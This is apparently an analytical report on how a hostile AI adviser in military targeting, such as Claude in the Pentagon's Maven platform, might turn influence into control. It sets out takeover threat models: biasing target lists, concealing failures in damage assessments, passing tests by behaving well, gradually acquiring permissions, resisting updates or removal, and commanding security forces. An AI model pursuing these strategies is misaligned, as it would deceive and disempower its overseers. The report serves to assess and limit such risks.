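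Auditing strikes takes staff, and Erfan's summary of the Minab inquiry lists staffing cuts and a "gutted" civilian-protection office among the causes, without giving numbers. If one person can review one strike a day, a team of 20 can complete the 1,360 reviews in 68 days, while a team of five would need 272 days, or about nine months. Even if the larger team began on the first day of the strikes, which lasted 38 days, it would finish a month after they ended.

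Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that targeting had become a dying career during two decades of military focus on counterterrorism. As early as 2017, he could barely find people to fill the posts. He also said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. Both points matter if a system is hostile, because the people who might catch it would also have to do its work by hand if commanders switched it off.

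### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic, Claude's developer, to accept "all lawful uses" of its models. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the same day that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a legal category for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage or subvert military systems. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out this history.

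The war with Iran began hours later, and Central Command used Claude in it. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the command used the model to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) says CBS News also reported that the Pentagon was still using it. This did not break Trump's order, which allowed for the phase-out.

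Civilian agencies stopped using Claude much faster than the Pentagon. The government's personnel office blocked it on the day of the order, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days from 5 March, until 1 September, to remove it. On 17 March Cameron Stanley said it would take more than a month even to start moving the Iran operations to another model, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). If he was right, US forces struck all 13,000 targets in the White House count before that move began.

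The pace varied within the armed forces too. *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* (Rozouvan and Barton, 2026) reports that by 20 March the Marine Corps had decided against using Claude in its version of Maven. Other parts took longer because, according to Scientific American, staff have to remove the model from each program separately, and any replacement needs security approval before it can run on a classified system. Lauren Kahn, who co-wrote the study of West Point cadets, told the magazine that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. Operators also have to learn the mistakes the new model tends to make.

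The Pentagon took 220 days to remove Claude, counting from the order to the BBC's report that it had stopped using Anthropic's tools. In June it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026). On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the change, said that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved off Anthropic and that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC published its report on 5 October, and Prensa Libre republished it as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of the BBC's reporting, says the Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August but found Claude in several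 systems.

That figure probably overstates the time an armed force needs to shut down a dangerous model. The sceptic can fairly say that the Pentagon chose to phase Claude out gradually because it wanted to keep Claude's help until it had a replacement. It could probably have blocked access within days, as the civilian agencies did, and fought the first weeks of the war with whatever Maven could do alone.

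Leaders made that choice even after they had publicly called the supplier a threat to national security. They would face the same temptation with a hostile model that was helping them win a war, and in some ways their position would be worse. In 2026 the President himself gave the order, Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with the change, and rival companies had models ready to test. Nobody first had to show that Claude was misleading its users. Officers who suspected a hostile model would need enough evidence to persuade a commander in the middle of a campaign, and based on the audit calculation, they might not have it for months.

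### Who could have pulled the plug

In a memorandum of 2 March, Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The California court found no evidence for this, and no one disputed that the company could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. It was also undisputed that Anthropic could not see what users typed, which would have limited its ability to notice a problem. Michael also argued that Claude was a "black box" that might contain hidden biases, but the government conceded that it was no riskier than any other black-box model.

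The developer presumably understands its model better than anyone else, but under this arrangement it cannot watch for misbehaviour on classified systems or stop the model remotely. The version used there recorded risk scores for users' requests, but the company could not see the scores, and the safeguard could not intervene. Only the Pentagon and its contractors could discover that something was wrong. One advantage of the arrangement is that a deployed model stays fixed. To change it, the company has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they approve it. However, a hostile model could pass those tests by behaving well during them.

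On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a case about a parallel designation under a different law. The majority held that officials had "reasonably feared" that the company might manipulate Claude's design to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because a company can shape a model before delivery even if it cannot access it afterwards.

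On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in mid-November. Meanwhile, the appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out.

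After the Pentagon removed Claude, other models took over its job. Michael said that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok faster. He also said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, whichever company made it. With several models available, the Pentagon could replace any of them more quickly next time and check each against the others, although models that read the same outdated database could all make the same mistake.

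Maven would be harder to replace than any model inside it, because it has taken over the work of the older systems that Croxton describes. To withdraw Maven, the armed forces would have to revive those systems or buy another platform, and retrain everyone who now relies on it.

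## What further authorities would turn influence into control

Claude stayed in the Pentagon's systems for months after the president ordered its removal, but no unit took orders from it in that time. So a system can be hard to remove without controlling anything. People can also lose control of a war without an AI taking control of it.

### Losing control without an AI gaining it

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Anyone in control must also be able to revise those goals. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and subordinates whose goals fit well enough with their own.

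Suppose a commander wants to halt the enemy's tanks, and a hostile system falsely reports that burning a certain depot will do it. The depot is burned, but the tanks keep coming. The commander's sensing has failed, so on this definition the commander has lost control of that part of the campaign. The government may still control the war, because it can change the plan, replace the commander or make peace. Chin and colleagues point out that losing control at a lower level need not mean losing it higher up. They also argue that disruption by AI can make people lose control even if no AI gains any. To control the campaign, the system would have to set goals for it and reliably achieve them.

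In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales describes three ways AI could leave people without power. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over humans. In incapacitation, they undermine people's ability to get what they want. In disenfranchisement, they play the key role in deciding humanity's future. A sabotaged target list is a small case of incapacitation. Domination would require a way to make people obey, and disenfranchisement would require influence over far more than a war.

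### Four conditions

An AI would have to meet four conditions to turn influence over target lists into decisive control. This list combines the work of several authors.

1. It can steer events towards its own ends.
2. It keeps what it gains.
3. It survives discovery.
4. Armed forces, or machines that do their work, still obey it when humans object.

Influence over a target list gives an AI some ability to steer a military campaign, but is far more useful for spoiling the campaign than for guiding it to a chosen political result.

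The AI would keep very little power from influencing target lists, because each day's list replaces the last and the war eventually ends. Officers' trust in the system might last, and so might the loss of staff who could do the work without it. Both could help the AI survive discovery for a while, but a government that was sure the system was hostile could still cut off its access.

Of the conditions for control, obedience is the one that influence over target lists does least to meet. Pilots fly to a target because a commander ordered them to, and if the commander rejects the list, the AI cannot make them go.

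The chance of meeting all four conditions is the product of the chance of meeting each one, given the ones before it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI has a 50% chance of steering events well enough, a 20% chance of keeping its gains, a 20% chance of surviving discovery and a 1% chance of being obeyed. Its chance of meeting all four is then one in 5,000. Perfect steering would only double that, while raising the chance of obedience to 50% would multiply it by 50, to one in 100. An authority that does little for targeting could therefore matter more than one that makes the target list far more persuasive.

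### What theories of takeover require

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. In the book's takeover scenario, the AI prepares in secret and acts openly only when it is so strong that it no longer needs secrecy. A targeting system that officers could switch off would, at best, still be in the preparation stage.

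In Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), many misaligned systems could seek power separately, and the catastrophe would come if their combined efforts permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity. No single AI would need to gain such a lead, so a hostile recommender could contribute without being able to take over by itself. Carlsmith thought people would more likely than not stop such systems even after their power-seeking had done more than $1 trillion of damage, and he put the chance of permanent disempowerment in that case at 40%.

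Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) is mainly about people who use AI to seize power. Coup leaders have always needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to take part. AI that did the work of those soldiers and officials would remove that check. The danger grows if the AI systems are loyal to one leader, if they have secret loyalties, or if a few people have exclusive access to the most capable AI. An AI with its own aims could also exploit the loss of that check, although that extends the paper's argument.

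In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), written for the research institute RAND, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon studied human extinction rather than takeover. They concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction: that objective, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and the ability to survive without people to maintain it. An AI could take over without the last of these, since it could make the people it ruled maintain its data centres.

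Influence over target lists would not be enough for a takeover on any of these accounts, but there is room for disagreement about how much it would contribute. People who expect a single AI to make a sudden bid for power will ask whether target lists help it prepare, while those who share Carlsmith's picture can count smaller but lasting gains by many systems.

### Stalin's lists

Joseph Stalin is the best-known case of someone gaining control of a state by managing lists. He became general secretary of the Soviet Communist Party in April 1922, and his staff helped to decide who filled party posts across the country. The historian Robert Daniels called the result a "circular flow of power". Officials who owed their jobs to Stalin's staff ran local party branches and influenced the choice of delegates to party congresses. The delegates elected the Central Committee, which kept Stalin in his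 post. At the congress of December 1925, Stalin's side defeated Grigory Zinoviev's by 559 votes to 65. Zinoviev's support came mostly from Leningrad, where he controlled the party organisation.

Another historian, James Harris, doubts that Stalin built a personal following this way. He found that the secretariat was overwhelmed by the number of posts it had to fill, and argues that regional leaders backed Stalin largely because he protected them from local rivals. On either account, the people who benefited from Stalin's decisions could return the favor with their votes.

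A hostile AI that influenced a target list could not expect help from the targets after a strike. Others may benefit, such as a deputy who succeeds a dead general, but they would have to know that the AI was responsible before they could return the favor. The AI could not tell them without risking discovery, and they might feel no gratitude if it did.

Stalin's later use of kill lists strengthened control he already had. In 1937 and 1938 he and his closest colleagues approved 383 lists with about 44,000 names, and most of those people were killed. By then he commanded the police who carried out the sentences, and he could fill the posts that the dead left empty.

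A hostile AI that recommended officers for promotion might be better placed to take over than one that recommended targets. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) lists troop records among the data that Maven combines, but it does not suggest that the system recommends promotions.

### Eight further authorities

The table shows which condition each authority would do most to meet and how far armed forces had publicly granted that authority to AI by the end of 2026.

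| Authority | Main condition it serves | Granted to an AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Damage assessment and intelligence | Steering; surviving discovery | In part, with people making the final judgement |
| Campaign objectives | Steering | No, though AI helps with planning |
| Weapon release | Obedience | Yes, within narrow limits |
| No-strike lists and rules of engagement | Keeping gains | No known case |
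| One model across many commands | Steering; surviving discovery | In part: one platform, several models |
| A say over its own updates or removal | Keeping gains; surviving discovery | No known case |
| Internal security forces | Obedience | No known case |
| Nuclear command | Surviving discovery | No known case |

### Judging results and setting aims

Reading damage assessments and writing them would help a hostile AI in different ways. An AI that can read them learns what its last recommendation achieved, which completes the loop of sensing, deciding and acting that Chin and colleagues describe. If a plan needs four correct predictions in a row, each with a 70% chance of being right, and the AI has to fix the plan in advance, it has a 24% chance of working. If the AI could spot each wrong prediction in time for one more equally good attempt, each step would have a 91% chance of success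 and the whole plan 69%.

An AI that writes the assessments can also hide its failures or report that a useless strike worked. This would delay discovery only until someone compared its reports with other evidence.

Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* follows a fictional attack through six stages, from data collection to the assessment afterwards, and reports that advanced armed forces already use the kinds of AI it describes. In the United States, people still make the final judgement.

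Influence over campaign objectives would give an AI more power to steer a campaign than ranking targets could. If the government wants an enemy army out of a province, a planner might choose to cut the army's supply lines or to threaten the enemy's capital. That choice becomes an objective for lower-level staff, who then look for targets that serve it. An AI that wrote these intermediate objectives would no longer need to bias the ranking, because an unbiased ranking would serve the objective it had chosen.

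The Pentagon is building AI for this kind of planning. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* announced in June that AI agents would continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders within seconds. The US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America are taking part. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the agents will support operational planning and "predictive targeting" under human supervision. The department says that Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. The Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, calls the project development and experimentation, so the announcement does not show that commanders already rely on it.

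The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes COA-GPT, an experimental Army planning tool that proposes courses of action. Researchers took it to a large exercise in California in July. They hope to cut planning from days or hours to seconds. Commanders could use the saved time to compare more plans or to act sooner.

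Neither project lets an AI decide the aim of a war. Leaders could still lose some control over the aim if every plan they saw came from the same system, but they could reject all the plans and state a different aim.

### Releasing weapons

An AI that could fire weapons by itself would meet part of the obedience condition, because no pilot or gunner could refuse. A swarm of 200 armed drones could do great damage in an afternoon, but if people had to recharge, rearm and repair the drones, the AI would have no force left by the evening unless those people kept working for it. To hold power over a state, it would need machines that could sustain themselves, or people who would maintain them willingly or out of fear.

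Defence Department Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, sets the main US policy on autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive doesn't ban such weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new lethal autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some systems are exempt, such as human-supervised ship and base defences that may have to stop many missiles at once. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

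The directive allows an approved autonomous weapon to select its own targets. Defense One's statement that Pentagon policy requires humans to select every target therefore fits officials' descriptions of Maven better than it fits the directive. Because the directive doesn't cover decision-support systems, an armed force could also let a system that recommends targets gain influence without triggering the review.

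Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and argues for an update. A clearer definition would help with a system that starts by giving advice and later gains a direct link to a drone.

Sari (2026) finds that armed forces have so far used autonomous weapons mainly against plainly military objects, such as incoming missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians. He expects better AI and sensors to widen the range of both targets and places. But a senior British military official said in a London lecture that machines were "already hunting humans" in Ukraine, according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. Both could be right, since Sari describes the main use so far and allows for exceptions.

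The Pentagon also plans to bring its drone efforts under a single command, and aims to start the command's operations in October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). People would lead the command, but if they connected its armed machines to the same software, a hostile system could reach many of them from one place.

### Britain's targeting plans

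British policy, published in 2022, requires human involvement "appropriate" to the circumstances in identifying, selecting and attacking targets. According to the Greek newspaper To Vima, Al Carns, the armed forces minister, has said that Britain must be able to remove the human from the process when required, because its adversaries will not accept the same limits. In February the government began reviewing the rules for uncrewed and autonomous systems. International lawyers told the Financial Times that no specific British commitment explicitly bans removing humans from targeting decisions.

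Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* calls the official wording vague to the point of meaninglessness. The wording does make it hard to predict what the policy would forbid, since a minister could argue that very little human involvement was appropriate in a fast attack. But this doesn't show that Britain has given an AI the power to kill without approval. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, report that the new government has strengthened its commitment to military AI. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticises the defence ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, nobody could tell whether strikes went wrong more often after humans left the process.

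Britain is building a Digital Targeting Web to link "sensors", "deciders" and "effectors", a term that includes weapons. RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* says the government has pledged more than £1 billion and promised a first working version in 2026 and delivery in 2027. The deciders can still be people, but once one network connects all three, replacing a human decider with an AI could be a change of settings rather than a new weapons programme. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* recommends changing how authority is delegated, with safeguards, so that European forces can target faster. Such delegation normally moves decisions to more junior officers, but it also leaves fewer senior people to notice if software has begun making those decisions.

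### Changing the rules

Authority to edit the no-strike list or the rules of engagement would help an AI keep the influence it had gained. A biased recommendation affects one strike, but a changed rule would keep applying without further action by the AI. If the rule applied to 4% of the 13,000 targets in Iran, it would affect 520. Officers would follow it because it was a rule, even if they distrusted the system's advice.

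A hostile AI could use the no-strike list to protect targets as well as expose them. It might add a data centre that ran copies of it, or the forces of a government that could help it later. The people it spared could repay it, but only if they knew it had protected them.

No armed force has publicly given an AI this authority, and Maven cannot alter the authoritative US target database. But an AI could get a school listed as a target without editing the database itself, by persuading officers that the school was a barracks.

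### One model in many commands

An AI that advised one headquarters would see only part of a war. If copies of it advised every headquarters, they could push campaigns in the same direction, and removing one would leave the rest. They could also defeat checks that looked independent. Suppose three staffs review every target and each misses 20% of the false ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss the same false target 0.8% of the time (0.2³). If they all rely on the same model and it misleads them in the same way, all three could miss as many as 20% of the false targets.

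The US armed forces come closest to this with Maven. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September that it was spreading to all the commands and the National Guard Bureau, as Harper reports. The Marine Corps says the platform integrates strategic, operational and tactical data for all joint functions.

Maven, however, is a platform, not a single model with one set of aims. The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* reports that the Pentagon has made deals with seven technology companies. Using several models makes it less likely that one hostile model would be everywhere at once. Copies of one model would also see different data and might have no way to share it, although copies with the same aims could sometimes act alike without communicating. Influence is still concentrated in the platform, because whatever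 decides which data reaches each model could mislead them all.

### Updates and removal

People keep control of a model partly because they can replace it with a better one. An AI with a say over its own updates could block changes to its aims or pass those aims on to its successor. If it could also refuse removal, officers could discover what it was doing and still be unable to stop it. Authority over its own updates and removal need not involve any weapon, but it would do more than any of the other seven authorities to meet the conditions on keeping gains and surviving discovery.

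No armed force is known to have given an AI model authority over its own retraining, but US rules give few of the details that would keep that decision clearly with humans. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, traced an imaginary AI programme and an ordinary software programme through the Pentagon's main process for buying software. They found that its instructions were weak or missing on what should trigger retraining, how to handle declining performance and how to trace a model's origins. Supplementary documents fill some of the gaps, but each programme office has to interpret them. An office without a clear rule might retrain a model when the model's own performance reports suggested it, which would give the model indirect influence over its retraining.

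AI also helps to write military software. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that guidance on this work took effect on 8 September. A model that writes code doesn't necessarily decide what gets installed. A hostile model would gain most if it could write the software that monitored it and no independent person reviewed that code.

### Troops and police at home

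Lists of foreign targets do little to help an AI control the state that uses them. If a president ordered a hostile system's removal, the system would need people or machines inside the country that would stop the officials sent to carry out the order. The obedience condition therefore depends heavily on internal security forces.

Human forces often refuse to help carry out a coup. During the coup attempt in Moscow in August 1991, officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. An AI that sent orders through human officers would risk the same refusal as soon as anyone questioned where the orders came from. Armed robots that obeyed the AI would remove that risk. Davidson and his co-authors warn that such robots could do the same for human coup leaders.

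No government is known to have put an AI in command of police or troops at home. Maven's spread to the National Guard Bureau is relevant because Guard units can serve inside the United States, under state governors or the president. The Guard's access to Maven doesn't put software in command of those units, but that access could matter more if the Guard began using the platform to identify people at home, because the methods used to find an enemy commander could also be used to find a political opponent.

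### Nuclear command

An AI that controlled nuclear weapons could threaten anyone who tried to remove it, which could help it survive discovery if people could not disarm the weapons first. But nuclear threats would be a crude way to rule, because the AI would still need other means to collect taxes or run a power grid. Carrying out a threat might also destroy the electricity and data centres that the AI needed. Vermeer and his RAND colleagues also thought that even a nuclear war was unlikely to kill everyone.

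In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear strike, and the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for actions critical to that decision. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, in service from 1985, is the best-known partial exception to human control. If its sensors detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the leadership, it could pass launch authority to officers in a bunker. According to most accounts, those officers would still have made the final decision.

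Fujimoto and Benz point to a less direct route. The Pentagon's 2022 strategy for connecting its command systems includes integrating nuclear command, control and communications. AI is central to the strategy's plans for interpreting incoming information. Like the adviser, but with much higher stakes, an AI doing that work could influence what a president believed about an attack without having any power to launch.

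### Which combinations would be enough

None of the eight authorities meets all four conditions alone. An AI that could fire drones but not prevent its own removal would probably lose control of the drones within hours or days. If it could block its removal but had no forces, soldiers with access to the power supply could cut its power.

The most dangerous pair of authorities an AI could hold is control over security forces and control over its own removal. An AI with both could stay in place after being discovered and compel people to keep it running. It would still need some ability to steer a government, but it could issue orders openly instead of hiding its aims in a ranking of targets. Influence over target lists would then add almost nothing to its power. It would be useful to a hostile AI mainly at an earlier stage, if good advice on targets helped the AI obtain the other authorities.

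### How an adviser could gain permissions

Stix and colleagues distinguish an AI system's affordances, which are the resources and connections through which it can affect the world, from its permissions, which are the authorisations to use them. A link to a drone's controls is an affordance, and approval to send commands over it is a permission. They warn that future systems could manipulate poorly informed users into granting more of both.

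A hostile AI adviser might not need to manipulate anyone at first, because useful software tends to spread. In March Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a formal Pentagon programme by the end of the fiscal year. In September Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said his job had moved beyond tactical uses, which he thought the department did very well, towards supply chains and logistics. People made these decisions for ordinary reasons, and no AI is known to have asked for them, but they fit the early part of the stepwise argument, in which a system that succeeds at one task is given a wider range of work.

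Failure can also lead officials to give an AI more authority. After the strike on the school in Minab, officials gave Maven more to do, which may well have been right. But a hostile AI adviser could learn to blame every mistake on too little access, and officers who had already seen better data improve its work would find this plausible.

An AI adviser would also have many chances to persuade officials. Suppose it asks for 20 small permissions over several years, and officials have a 10% chance of granting each one. The chance that they grant at least one is about 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). The requests could go to different offices that don't know what the others have granted.

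An AI system's permissions accumulate unless someone withdraws them. If an armed force grants six a year and never reviews them, the system has 30 after five years. If each permission lapses after a year and none are renewed, the system never has more than six. Requiring renewal only helps if officials check whether the system still needs each permission, because if they renew everything automatically, it will still have 30 after five years.

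### Limiting affordances and permissions

Stix and colleagues propose that armed forces and other users first ask whether a task requires an affordance. If it does, they should consider everything the affordance makes possible and allow only the minimum needed. A system that ranks targets needs to read intelligence, but it doesn't need to send orders to aircraft, edit the no-strike list or approve its own software updates. An advantage of this approach is that it doesn't require knowing whether the AI is hostile.

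*Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) describes a way to choose which permissions to remove. Users give the AI realistic test questions and identify the permissions it would need to act on its wrong answers. They then remove any of those permissions that the right answer does not require.

In an example from Pistillo and colleagues, an AI handles 11 pages of handwritten notes from a top-secret briefing. Some lines have no classification marking, and an analyst with only secret clearance asks for a summary. The AI answers wrongly if it marks the lines itself without telling anyone, or if it includes unmarked lines in the summary. The right answer is to suggest markings for a human to review and leave the unmarked lines out of the summary. Pistillo and colleagues list ten permissions that the wrong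 answers could involve. Removing two of them, the permissions to add markings to the notes and to summarise unmarked lines, blocks every wrong answer and still allows the right one.

The example is close to current practice. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a trial that began in October. An AI that could raise a document's classification could also keep it from people who might recognise a problem.

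Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limits, including unrealistic tests and models that recognise when they are being tested. A hostile model could give only correct answers in the test, leaving its users no errors to work back from. The users would do better to imagine the worst answers themselves and remove the permissions those answers would require.

Target ranking is a harder problem, because an AI needs the same permission to put a bridge first for honest reasons as for hostile ones. Limiting permissions therefore can't remove the influence that comes with the job, but it can keep the AI from also controlling weapons, rules, updates or troops. To check the ranking itself, an armed force still needs people with their own evidence and a list of targets that the AI did not write.
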